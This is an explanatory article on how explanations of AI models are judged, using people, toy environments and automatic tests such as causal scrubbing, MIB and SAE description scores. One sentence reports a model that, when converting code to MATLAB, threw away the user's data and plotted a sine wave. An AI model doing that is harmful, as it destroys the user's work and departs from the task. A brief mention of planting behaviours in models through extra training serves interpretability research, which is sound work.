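# Judging explanations of AI models with people and with toy environments, and how both compare with automatic tests

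## What an explanation of a model claims and what makes it good

An explanation of an AI model is a claim about why the model produced some output, or about what some part of the model does. The field that produces these explanations is called interpretability or explainable AI. It exists because nobody writes down the rules that a modern model follows. Engineers train a network on data until its outputs are good enough, and the result is a very large collection of numbers with no explanation of what they mean.

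Researchers have many methods for explaining AI models but few agreed ways to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Some ask people to judge an explanation or to use it. Others try the explanation method in a toy environment, an artificial dataset or model built so that they know the right explanation in advance. The option that takes the least effort is an automatic test, a score that a computer calculates without a person judging each case. How much any of these approaches can establish depends on what the explanation claims.

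### One mistake, four explanations

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, made about a small function in a user's animation script. The function, `randomNum(max, min)`, picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including `max`, then adds `min`. So `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameter name `max` is misleading, because its value is not the maximum. Why did Gemma get the range wrong?

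One kind of answer is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. An attribution for this case might give 0.4 to the word `max`, 0.3 to `min` in the first line, and almost nothing to the `+ min` that does the adding (these figures are invented). Many methods get such numbers from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if that part of the input changed slightly. For images, the result is a heat map. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Morcos and Leavitt, 2020) gives the example of a map that highlights a cat's ears. An attribution is a rather limited claim, because it shows which parts of the input had influence but not what the model did with them. A high number on `max` is equally consistent with a model that misread the name and one that used the value 10 correctly.

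A second kind of explanation describes a part of the model. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. Each position in the list is called a neuron, and most neurons do not stand for a single concept. The usual account, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap and every neuron helps represent many of them.

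A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to pull the overlap apart. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an internal code. The sparse version has a code with far more units than the activation has numbers, and its training pushes it to use only a few of them at once. In symbols, for an activation *x*:

- the encoder computes *f* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), where σ sets small or negative values to zero;
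- the decoder rebuilds *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>;
- training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² while keeping most entries of *f* at zero.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls each entry of *f* a latent, now the standard name. Sparsity can come from a penalty on the total size of *f*. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes another method, in which each latent has a learned threshold and any value below it becomes zero. Either way, the SAE rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions, one per active latent. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept.

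Researchers can only hope that the latents will be readable. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards the SAE for reconstruction alone, and unreadable latents would satisfy that objective just as well. After training, a person or a language model labels a latent by looking at the passages where it is most active and writing down what they have in common. For example, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, lists one from a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, that GPT-4o mini labelled "terms associated with counterfactual reasoning and causal inference". Its SAE has about 16,000 latents, of which about 75 are active at a time on average. For the range mistake, an invented equivalent would be a latent labelled "upper limit of a numeric range" that is active on the word `max`. Such a label may describe what the latent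 does, or only something that tends to occur alongside it. A description score, which measures how well a language model can predict from the label when the latent is active, does not distinguish between the two.

The one real reading of Gemma's activations for this case comes from a natural-language autoencoder, a newer tool that turns a whole activation into an English description without using latents in between. Anthropic's post on the paper *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, quotes the tool's output: "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This is exactly the misreading that the parameter names make likely. The output describes a state of the model, but not whether that state led to the wrong answer.

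A circuit hypothesis does make that sort of claim, because it names the components involved and assigns each a job. In an invented hypothesis for Gemma, some components read `max` as an upper limit, others carry that limit to the place where the model writes the range, and the components that could do the addition contribute little. The best-known real example comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, and Šekrst and Geld retell it. The team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph of the internal steps showed a "Texas" component becoming active before the model produced "Austin". The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin was still a guess at that point. The team then replaced the Texas component with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

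This is about as good as evidence for an internal explanation gets, but the components belonged to a substitute network that the researchers had trained to imitate the original model in a more readable form. They measured the effect on the original model's output, which keeps the check partly independent of the substitute. The number of parts is another difficulty. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used latents as the parts of a circuit, between about 10,700 and 31,100 of them per example received a nonzero share of the credit.

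Finally, one can ask the model to explain itself. Karvonen and colleagues give a first-person account of the range mistake, "I over-indexed on the parameter names min/max rather than tracing the arithmetic." This account comes from the investigation of the mistake, not from Gemma, and the researchers used accounts like it to train models to explain themselves. A model's own account is the easiest explanation to get and to read, but its fluency is no evidence that it is true. Such accounts can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave models' accounts of themselves to other models that had to predict what the first models would do. For the best explainers, the accounts corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

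### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

An explanation can be good in at least three senses: faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates these two. Usefulness is how much better a person or an automated agent does a task with the explanation than without it. A lot of confusion in this field comes from measuring one of the three and reporting another.

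None of these means that the model is right. Gemma's range was wrong, but an explanation of that error can still be perfectly faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point about models' accounts of themselves in general.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, many programmers would accept that Gemma answered 2 to 9 because it worked out that the random part runs from 0 to 9, then added 2 to the bottom of the range but not to the top. This explanation is probably false, or at best misses the main point, because the error nearly vanished when Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, and a mistake in addition should be just as common under any names.

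This happens to whole methods as well as to single explanations. Morcos and Leavitt describe a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of an image model's trained parameters with random ones. Many attribution methods still produced nearly the same heat maps. The maps largely traced edges, which people also find important, so they looked sensible whether or not they had anything to do with the model.

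An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer highlighting and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be a false statement about the model. Conversely, a printout of every multiplication behind Gemma's answer would be entirely faithful, but nobody could use it. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, add that usefulness depends on the task. Learning about Gemma's weakness for parameter names would be quite useful to someone deciding whether to let Gemma review code, but useless to a programmer who wants to know the range of `randomNum`.

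Another case from Karvonen and colleagues shows that an explanation can be plausible without being useful. A user asked Gemma what goals streamers on Twitch, the video platform, tend to set, and named no channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". This is the name of a famous streamer, and descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, so it seemed plausible that Gemma had chosen the channel for that reason. In fact, "xqc" was the default value in the definition of an unrelated tool, and the behaviour stopped when the researchers changed that default. They had asked an AI agent to estimate beforehand the probability that the change would matter. The agent gave 0.56 without the activation descriptions and 0.32 with them, so the descriptions made its prediction worse.

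Which property matters most depends on who relies on the explanation and for what. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than no explanation in this case.

### Why real models come without an answer key

The obvious way to settle this would be to compare explanations with the right one, but for real models no right explanation is known. A reason is a description of a model's activations, and nothing in the activations identifies one description as the right one. In that sense, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is right to describe a model's decision process as not directly observable. The lack of a known right explanation is often blamed on the model being a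 black box, which is not quite accurate, because anyone with the hardware can download Gemma and read every activation.

The model's makers cannot supply the answer key either. They chose the data and the training objective, but training strengthens the model's reliance on any cue that reduces its error, including cues nobody had in mind. For example, Karvonen and colleagues traced a behaviour that no specification would have listed. When converting code to MATLAB, a model threw away the user's data and plotted a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts, but never with R or JavaScript. For the same reason, asking experts which parts of the input *should* matter records their expectations, and an explanation that matched those expectations perfectly could be wrong about the model.

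Several explanations of the same behaviour can also be correct at once. Karvonen and colleagues consider only claims about behaviour that can be tested by editing the prompt, which they distinguish from claims about the model's internal computation and about the training data that produced the behaviour. The range mistake could have a true explanation of each kind: the parameter names misled Gemma, certain latents carried the idea of an upper limit into the answer, and in most of the code Gemma trained on, a parameter named `max` really was the maximum. Only the first of these has been tested. An evaluator who judges a circuit hypothesis by comparing it with the behavioural claim may therefore reject a correct explanation.

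A model's behaviour alone cannot show which mechanism produced it, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Christoph Molnar calls this the Rashomon effect in the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, where he explains that two models with the same task can make similar predictions from different features. Šekrst and Geld apply the point to the Dallas experiment, where the substitute network counts as faithful if its outputs match the original model's, even if its readable parts correspond to nothing in the original.

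Even with an answer key, we could only grade an explanation by degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the model, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

Experiments can partly test an explanation. If it implies that a certain edit will change the output, a researcher can make the edit and check. But confirming that prediction does not prove the explanation behind it. Karvonen and colleagues' system ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour in the evaluation set before writing an explanation. They still treat only the measured outcomes as ground truth, because they expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete.

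### Tests with people, tests without people, and toy environments

The standard way to sort evaluations is by who takes part and how close the task is to the real one. This scheme comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017).

At the most demanding level, which they call application-grounded, real users do their real work with the explanation. For instance, doctors diagnose patients and the researcher counts errors. The comparison they recommend is an explanation from another person, which is a harder standard than no explanation. Application-grounded tests measure usefulness directly, but they take a lot of scarce experts' time.

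Human-grounded tests use people but simplify the task so that laypeople can take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several designs, which measure different things. Studies in which participants pick the better of two explanations measure plausibility, as do studies in which people rate explanations. A simulation test, in which participants predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, measures usefulness for one specific purpose. In a variant, participants must work out what change to the input would produce a different output.

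The remaining level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people and includes automatic tests. It uses a formal property as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree, on the theory that people follow shallow trees more easily than deep ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these tests most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or property used, but they also allow them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Researchers have often skipped this validation. Morcos and Leavitt complained that many studies of methods intended for human users included no controlled experiments with people.

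Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. Their levels of evaluation therefore differ in realism and cost, and no level is specifically for testing faithfulness. As a result, the imaginary system with the punctuation marks could do well in a test with real users on their real task.

Toy environments address that gap and form a category alongside the three levels. They are defined by having a known correct answer to check explanations against, and people may or may not take part. A researcher can train a model on data generated from a known rule, or build a model transparent enough to read directly and compare its workings with the explanation. Researchers can also give a language model extra training to plant a behaviour for explanation methods to find. Sokol and Vogt also count human annotations of real data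 as ground truth, such as the regions of an image that people marked as important. These annotations belong in a separate category because they record what people would have looked at, so agreement with them is evidence that an explanation is plausible.

Researchers test explanations with people because most explanations are meant for people, and no computed score can show by itself that a reader understood one. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. To judge faithfulness, researchers use toy environments, where somebody does know how the model works. Molnar writes that real-world data contains no ground truth for explanations, but simulated data can offer something resembling it.

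## How automatic tests score an explanation and where they mislead

An automatic test changes the input or the model, or has a language model make predictions from a written description, and turns the result into a score. The test depends on the type of explanation. Removal tests are used for feature attributions, causal scrubbing for circuit hypotheses, and description scores for the labels of neurons and latents.

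### Removing the words that an attribution calls important

If an attribution has found the words that mattered, deleting them should change the model's output a lot, and deleting everything else should change it very little. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into formulas in the ERASER benchmark of 2020. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives, on the input *x*, to the answer it originally chose. Let *r* be the words that the attribution ranks highest, and *x* ∖ *r* the input without them. Then:

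- comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* ∖ *r*)
- sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r*)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an attribution picks out the words "superb" and "moving". Without these two words the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. With only these two words it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Despite the name, a low sufficiency is good, because it means the chosen words were enough to give nearly the original output.

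An attribution gives every word a number, so the tester has to choose how many words count as important. ERASER avoids a single cut-off by averaging the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Deleting any ten words from a short review will probably change the output, so the scores also need a baseline, and the obvious one is deleting the same number of words at random.

Removal tests mislead mainly because deleting part of an input creates one unlike the training data. For example, Gemma got the range of the function `randomNum(max, min)` wrong, and deleting `max` everywhere leaves code that does not run. Gemma might well give a different range for that code, but this could be because the name had misled it or because the code no longer made sense. An attribution method can therefore score high on comprehensiveness by finding the words whose removal most damages the text, even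 if the model hardly relied on them when the text was intact. Images have the same problem, because the model may react to the shape of a greyed-out patch.

One fix is to retrain the model. ROAR, a procedure Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. Many popular attribution methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. Retraining gets the model used to missing pixels, but the score then applies to a new model, which may have learned to rely on whatever pixels remained.

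Replacing words takes less compute than retraining the model. Renaming the parameters `a` and `b`, which nearly eliminated Gemma's error, keeps the code valid and removes only the misleading names. But someone has to think of a suitable replacement for each case, whereas a computer can delete words from a million inputs automatically.

### Swapping activations that a hypothesis calls interchangeable

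A circuit hypothesis is about the inside of a model, so its test must change activations instead of words. Researchers often set a component's activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and check whether the model still works. This has the same weakness as deleting words, because the component may never take either value on a real input. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead replaces the activation with the component's activation on another input.

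The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* shows how replacing a module's activation with its average can mislead. A model that predicts a number might give larger answers when one of its modules is set to its average activation, even if that module is irrelevant to the data at hand. Averaging the module then increases the error on examples where the model already guesses too high, which makes the module look important, and reduces the error where the model guesses too low, which makes it look harmful. Using activations from other inputs avoids this, because the module really takes those values.

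Causal scrubbing uses such swaps to test a whole hypothesis at once. Redwood Research illustrate it with a small network that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D checks whether either condition holds. Component C and the third number are supposed to be irrelevant. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3 both times. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one input can therefore stand in for its activation on the other. The full procedure is:

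1. Pick a reference input and start from the model's output.
2. For each component with a job in the hypothesis, pick another input at random on which that job has the same result, and use the activation from there.
3. For components that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use the activation from any input at all.
4. Do the same for the components that feed into each of these, back to the start of the network, and compute the output from the mixture.
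5. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are.

If the hypothesis is true, the average loss should stay about the same, because every swap was harmless by its own account. The usual score puts this "scrubbed" loss on a scale between two others:

loss recovered = (*L*<sub>random</sub> − *L*<sub>scrubbed</sub>) / (*L*<sub>random</sub> − *L*<sub>model</sub>)

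Here *L*<sub>model</sub> is the loss of the untouched model and *L*<sub>random</sub> is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. If the model loss is 0.2, the randomised loss is 1.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.5, the hypothesis recovers (1.2 − 0.5) / (1.2 − 0.2), or 70%.

The percentage is less meaningful than it looks because it can be negative or greater than 100%, and its zero point represents very poor performance. As the appendix notes, a model that confidently gives shuffled answers has a higher loss than one that has learned nothing and spreads its probability across the possible answers. A hypothesis can therefore score above zero while explaining nothing about how the model gets answers right.

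The method has been most useful for improving hypotheses step by step. Redwood Research used it to study induction in a two-layer language model. Induction means continuing a repeated phrase. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text now reaches "A", the model predicts "B". A simple hypothesis about the components responsible recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then expanded it to include more routes for information, such as letting the model compare three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one when looking for the repetition. With these and a few other changes, the hypothesis recovered 86%.

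More specific hypotheses tend to score lower, because they permit more swaps. For a small model that checks whether brackets balance, two pairs of claims about its components recovered 88% and 84%, but all three claims together recovered 72%. An evaluator who goes by the score alone will therefore favour vague hypotheses.

### When errors cancel

Causal scrubbing can also give a false hypothesis a perfect score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows this with a calculation that can be checked by hand. The input is a short list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1. The correct answer is the sum of the list, but the model outputs the sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis wrongly claims that the model ignores the last entry.

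Causal scrubbing tests this claim by replacing the last entry with a random one. Half the time the new entry is the same as the old one, and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes −1, which lowers the output by 2 and makes it correct by accident. In the remaining quarter a −1 becomes 1, and the error grows to 4. The average error is still 2. With random labels the average error is 6, so the loss recovered is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%.

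Checking the loss on individual examples as well as the average fixes this problem. For lists ending in 1, the average error falls from 2 to 1, and for lists ending in −1 it rises from 2 to 3. The error should not change in either case if the last entry is irrelevant. According to the post, researchers at Redwood had also begun to check individual examples.

Cancellation is more likely when the model does badly at the task, because some outputs then have room to improve. This is a problem when explaining a mistake, such as Gemma's with the range. However, causal scrubbing can also use properties of the output other than the loss. For example, one could measure how often Gemma gives the particular wrong answer, 2 to 9. If it nearly always does, swaps can hardly make that answer more frequent, so little can offset a decrease.

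Checking individual examples cannot distinguish hypotheses that agree on every input in the dataset. If `max` were always the first parameter, causal scrubbing could not distinguish a component that reads the name `max` from one that reads whichever parameter comes first. It also cannot distinguish two algorithms that compute the same result, so the hypothesis "this part sorts the list" would get a perfect score whichever sorting algorithm the model used. This is a problem only if someone then assumes the model uses a particular algorithm.

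It is also unclear how high a score an explanation needs. One of the method's authors wrote in a later comment on Redwood Research's post that they had wrongly thought they knew how to interpret the numbers. They would have been inclined to accept an explanation that recovered 95%, but could not tell whether one that recovered 20% or 50% was mostly right or basically wrong. They recommended checking instead whether an explanation helps with another task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

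### MIB and the search for circuits

Scores are easier to interpret when there is something to compare them with. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside models, provides such comparisons for methods that search for circuits. One of its tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Each input comes with a fixed counterfactual, a version with something changed, such as the names.

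To test a circuit, MIB lets its components run normally and gives all other components the activations they have on the counterfactual input. Let *m* be how strongly the model then prefers the correct answer to the answer for the counterfactual. The score is

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(empty circuit))

*f* is the same kind of ratio as loss recovered. In an invented example, *m* is 4 for the whole model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, so *f* is 6/8, or 0.75. MIB calls *f* faithfulness, but *f* measures only how much of the model's preference the circuit reproduces.

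Before MIB, researchers typically chose one circuit size and reported *f* at that size, which made methods hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues compute *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. It is higher for circuits that do the task well, and can be greater than 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1. Its best value is 0, for circuits that match the model, including its faults, so CMD is usually the better choice for explaining a mistake.

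MIB includes two checks on the scores themselves. One is a set of random circuits, which get a CMD of about 0.7. The other is a small model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit, so they can measure how often a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows some of Mueller and colleagues' results for the task with the names.

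| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD on Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Swap each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimate the effect of each swap from the gradient | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, averaged over steps between the two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, averaged over steps between the two sets of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

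The four real methods score almost the same on GPT-2, but their scores on the known circuit range from 0.28 to 0.81. The method that measures every effect exactly has the best CMD on GPT-2 but does worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, and that the effects of single swaps may not predict the effect of many swaps together. The known circuit is in a different model, so the comparison with GPT-2 is not quite direct, but I still would not conclude from a good CMD alone that a method has found the right connections.

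MIB also tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular value, such as the carried 1 in an addition. For 17 + 25, the model should carry a 1 and answer 42. The test takes the part of the activation that the method identified as the carry and replaces it with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the method found the right part, the model should now leave out the carried 1 and answer 32. On this task, distributed alignment search, which learns from examples of the intended value, succeeded 65% of the time at the best layer of Llama-3.1. Across the tasks, SAE latents were no better than plain neurons for locating such values.

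Other researchers have since submitted methods to the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that averaging the scores of four circuit methods raised CPR on GPT-2's name task to 2.43, from 1.85 for the best all-round method in the original benchmark. CMD stayed at 0.03, which was already close to the best possible value. The results include no known-circuit scores for the new methods, so it is unclear whether they also find the right connections more often.

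### Predicting when a latent is active

Description scores test a description by having a language model make predictions from it. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the approach in 2023 with the simulation score. A language model reads the description of a neuron and predicts the neuron's activation on every token of some text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed two simpler tasks in 2024. In detection, the language model uses the description to decide which texts contain a token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the language model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

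Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, use a version of detection. GPT-4o mini first sees texts in which the latent is active, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and writes a description. The test then uses 14 unlabelled texts in random order:

- 10 texts drawn at random;
- 2 texts on which the latent is most active;
- 2 importance-weighted texts, drawn with a probability proportional to the latent's activation.

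A language model reads the description and predicts which of the texts activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions. The test includes importance-weighted texts because a latent may respond to one thing when strongly active and to something else when weakly active.

Scores based on so few texts need careful reading. Most latents are rarely active, so the 10 random texts will often contain no activation. A judge that answered "no" to every text would then get 10 out of 14 right, a score of 0.71, so a score of 0.75 is hardly better than always answering "no".

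The choice of texts matters even more. Imagine a latent that is active only on the word "Paris", with the description "cities". If the four texts that activate the latent mention Paris and the ten random ones mention no city, the judge will classify all 14 correctly, giving the description a perfect score. Even if one random text mentions Berlin, the score only drops to 13 out of 14, or 0.93. The fix is to add texts that fit the description but do not activate the latent, such as passages about Berlin and Lyon. A program can search for these by asking a language model for texts that match the description and then checking the latent's activation on each.

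Sparse autoencoders can produce the same mistake systematically. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a latent seems to stand for "words that start with S" but stays inactive on some of these words because another latent activates on them instead. The latent might respond to 95% of the words and miss an arbitrary 5%. The description would then be slightly false, but the test would seldom detect the error, since its positive examples come from texts where the latent *is* active. In SAEBench, description scores generally rose as SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, even though absorption got worse for every design tested.

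### High scores for random networks

A description can also be accurate without telling us anything about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on language models whose parameters were random. (A transformer is the type of network behind current language models.) They used the Pythia family, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

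- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all its parameters replaced by random numbers of a similar scale;
- a model with random parameters except for its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and the matching numbers at the output;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the descriptions and did the fuzzing task. They scored its performance on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed close to 0.5. On small models, the trained version scored higher. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found in 2023 that description scores could distinguish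 trained from random single-layer models.

A random network can have latents that are easy to describe, probably because the text itself has patterns. Scores collapsed in the control, where the same word no longer had the same embedding. Without that change, a random network processes "Paris" the same way each time, so an SAE can find a latent that is active on "Paris" and little else. The description "the word Paris" is then correct. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, even in later layers. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts.

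I think the individual descriptions are accurate, because preserving patterns in the text is a simple computation that the random network really does perform. Heap and colleagues accept that the result can be read this way, rather than as a failure of the test, and an earlier title of their paper was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Even so, I don't think the average score alone is evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. An evaluator who uses it for that purpose should run the same test on a randomised copy of the model and report both scores, along with a measure of how many different tokens each latent responds to.

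Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the SAE. They gave part of the SAE random values and prevented training from changing them, or allowed only small changes. These restricted SAEs reached a description score of 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single latents match known concepts. The description scores come from a single run, so the gap of 0.03 could be larger or smaller in another. The restricted SAEs could also still learn a good deal. In the mildest version, each latent's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. The result shows that an SAE can get a high description score despite severe limits on what it could learn, but it doesn't show that random SAEs are as good as trained ones.

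### What automatic tests do well

Automatic tests are still useful, and for some jobs they are the only practical option. They are repeatable as long as the texts, the counterfactuals and the judge stay the same. Description scores are a little less repeatable, because a company can change or withdraw the language model that acts as judge. MIB keeps a private test set so that researchers cannot tune a method to the examples that decide its score.

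Automatic tests are also fast. SAEBench scores 1,000 latents in about nine minutes, so an SAE with 16,000 latents would take about two and a half hours. Researchers can therefore score every latent instead of a sample, and pick out the worst descriptions for a person to inspect. Paulo and colleagues found that language models' judgements correlated with people's on this task, so the ranking is a reasonable way to choose what to inspect first.

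Automatic tests are also fast enough for comparisons too large for human volunteers. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs and tested some of them at six points during training. On many tests, the SAEs made most of their progress in the first 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full training run.

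## Asking people to rate or write explanations

People are far too slow to score every latent of an SAE, but they can judge a few hundred explanations in a reasonable time. In a rating study, participants score explanations they are given. In a common variant, they look at the passages that activate a latent, try to write an explanation themselves, and record whether they found one.

### How to run a rating study

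The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a question and a scale. If the question is "How good is this explanation?", one rater may score its clarity and another its accuracy. "Does this description fit all 20 passages?" is narrower. A three-point scale with a written definition of each point also leaves less room for personal habits than an undefined scale from 1 to 10.
2. Sample the explanations at random from everything the method produced. Examples that researchers pick by hand tend to be the best ones.
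3. Hide which method produced each explanation and shuffle the order, since raters may favour the method they hope will win.
4. Choose the raters. They should resemble the people who will eventually rely on the explanations, because experts and beginners can give quite different scores.
5. Have several people rate the same explanations without consulting each other.
6. Measure how well they agree. If the raters' scores are unrelated to each other, their average is hardly a measurement of the explanations.

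The percentage of items on which two raters agree is a poor measure for the last step, because raters who give nearly everything the same score will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p*<sub>o</sub> be the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> the share on which they would agree if their answers were unrelated. Then

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

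Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything worse.

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 latents. Each calls 90 of them interpretable, and the raters give the same answer for 90 of the 100. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the latents and no to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had called half of the latents interpretable, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

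The figure is only 0.44, even though the raters agreed nine times out of ten, because they often disagreed about which latents were bad. Both raters must have accepted 85 latents and both rejected 5, and they must have differed on the other 10. So 15 latents were rejected by at least one rater, but only 5 of those by both. Someone who wanted a list of uninterpretable latents would get a very different list from each rater.

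Kappa can be low even when the raters are careful and the question is clear. If all the explanations are about equally good, the raters have few real differences to agree on, and kappa will be close to 0 even if they would easily recognise a bad explanation. Researchers can check for this by mixing in some explanations that are almost certainly wrong, such as descriptions of other latents. If the raters cannot pick these out, the problem is with the raters or the question.

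### Two rating studies of sparse autoencoders

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) followed most of this procedure to compare two kinds of SAE. In the ordinary SAEs of the time, the penalty that kept most latents at zero also made the SAE systematically underestimate the active ones. A gated SAE computes separately which latents are active and how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first computation. Gated SAEs rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active latents, but that did not show that people could interpret their latents as well as those of ordinary SAEs. The gated design is now more than two years old, but the study is still a good model for a protocol.

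Five raters judged 150 latents from SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven raters judged 192 from SAEs trained on Gemma-7B. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which SAE each came from. For each latent, they read the text that activated it, especially the strongest examples, and wrote an explanation if they could find one. They then answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the latent was interpretable. Because of a debugging problem, the raters judged latents from Gemma's attention SAEs separately, so they knew which part of the model those latents came from, but not whether they came from a gated SAE.

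The analysis compared 171 pairs of latents. Each pair had one gated and one ordinary latent from the same layer and part of the model, rated by the same person, so a strict rater lowered both scores equally. Counting "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, the gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The *p*-value was 0.060, so a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if gated latents were no more interpretable than ordinary ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the gated latents were at least comparable to the ordinary ones, but could not say they were better. Halving the width of the interval would have required about four times as many pairs, or nearly 700.

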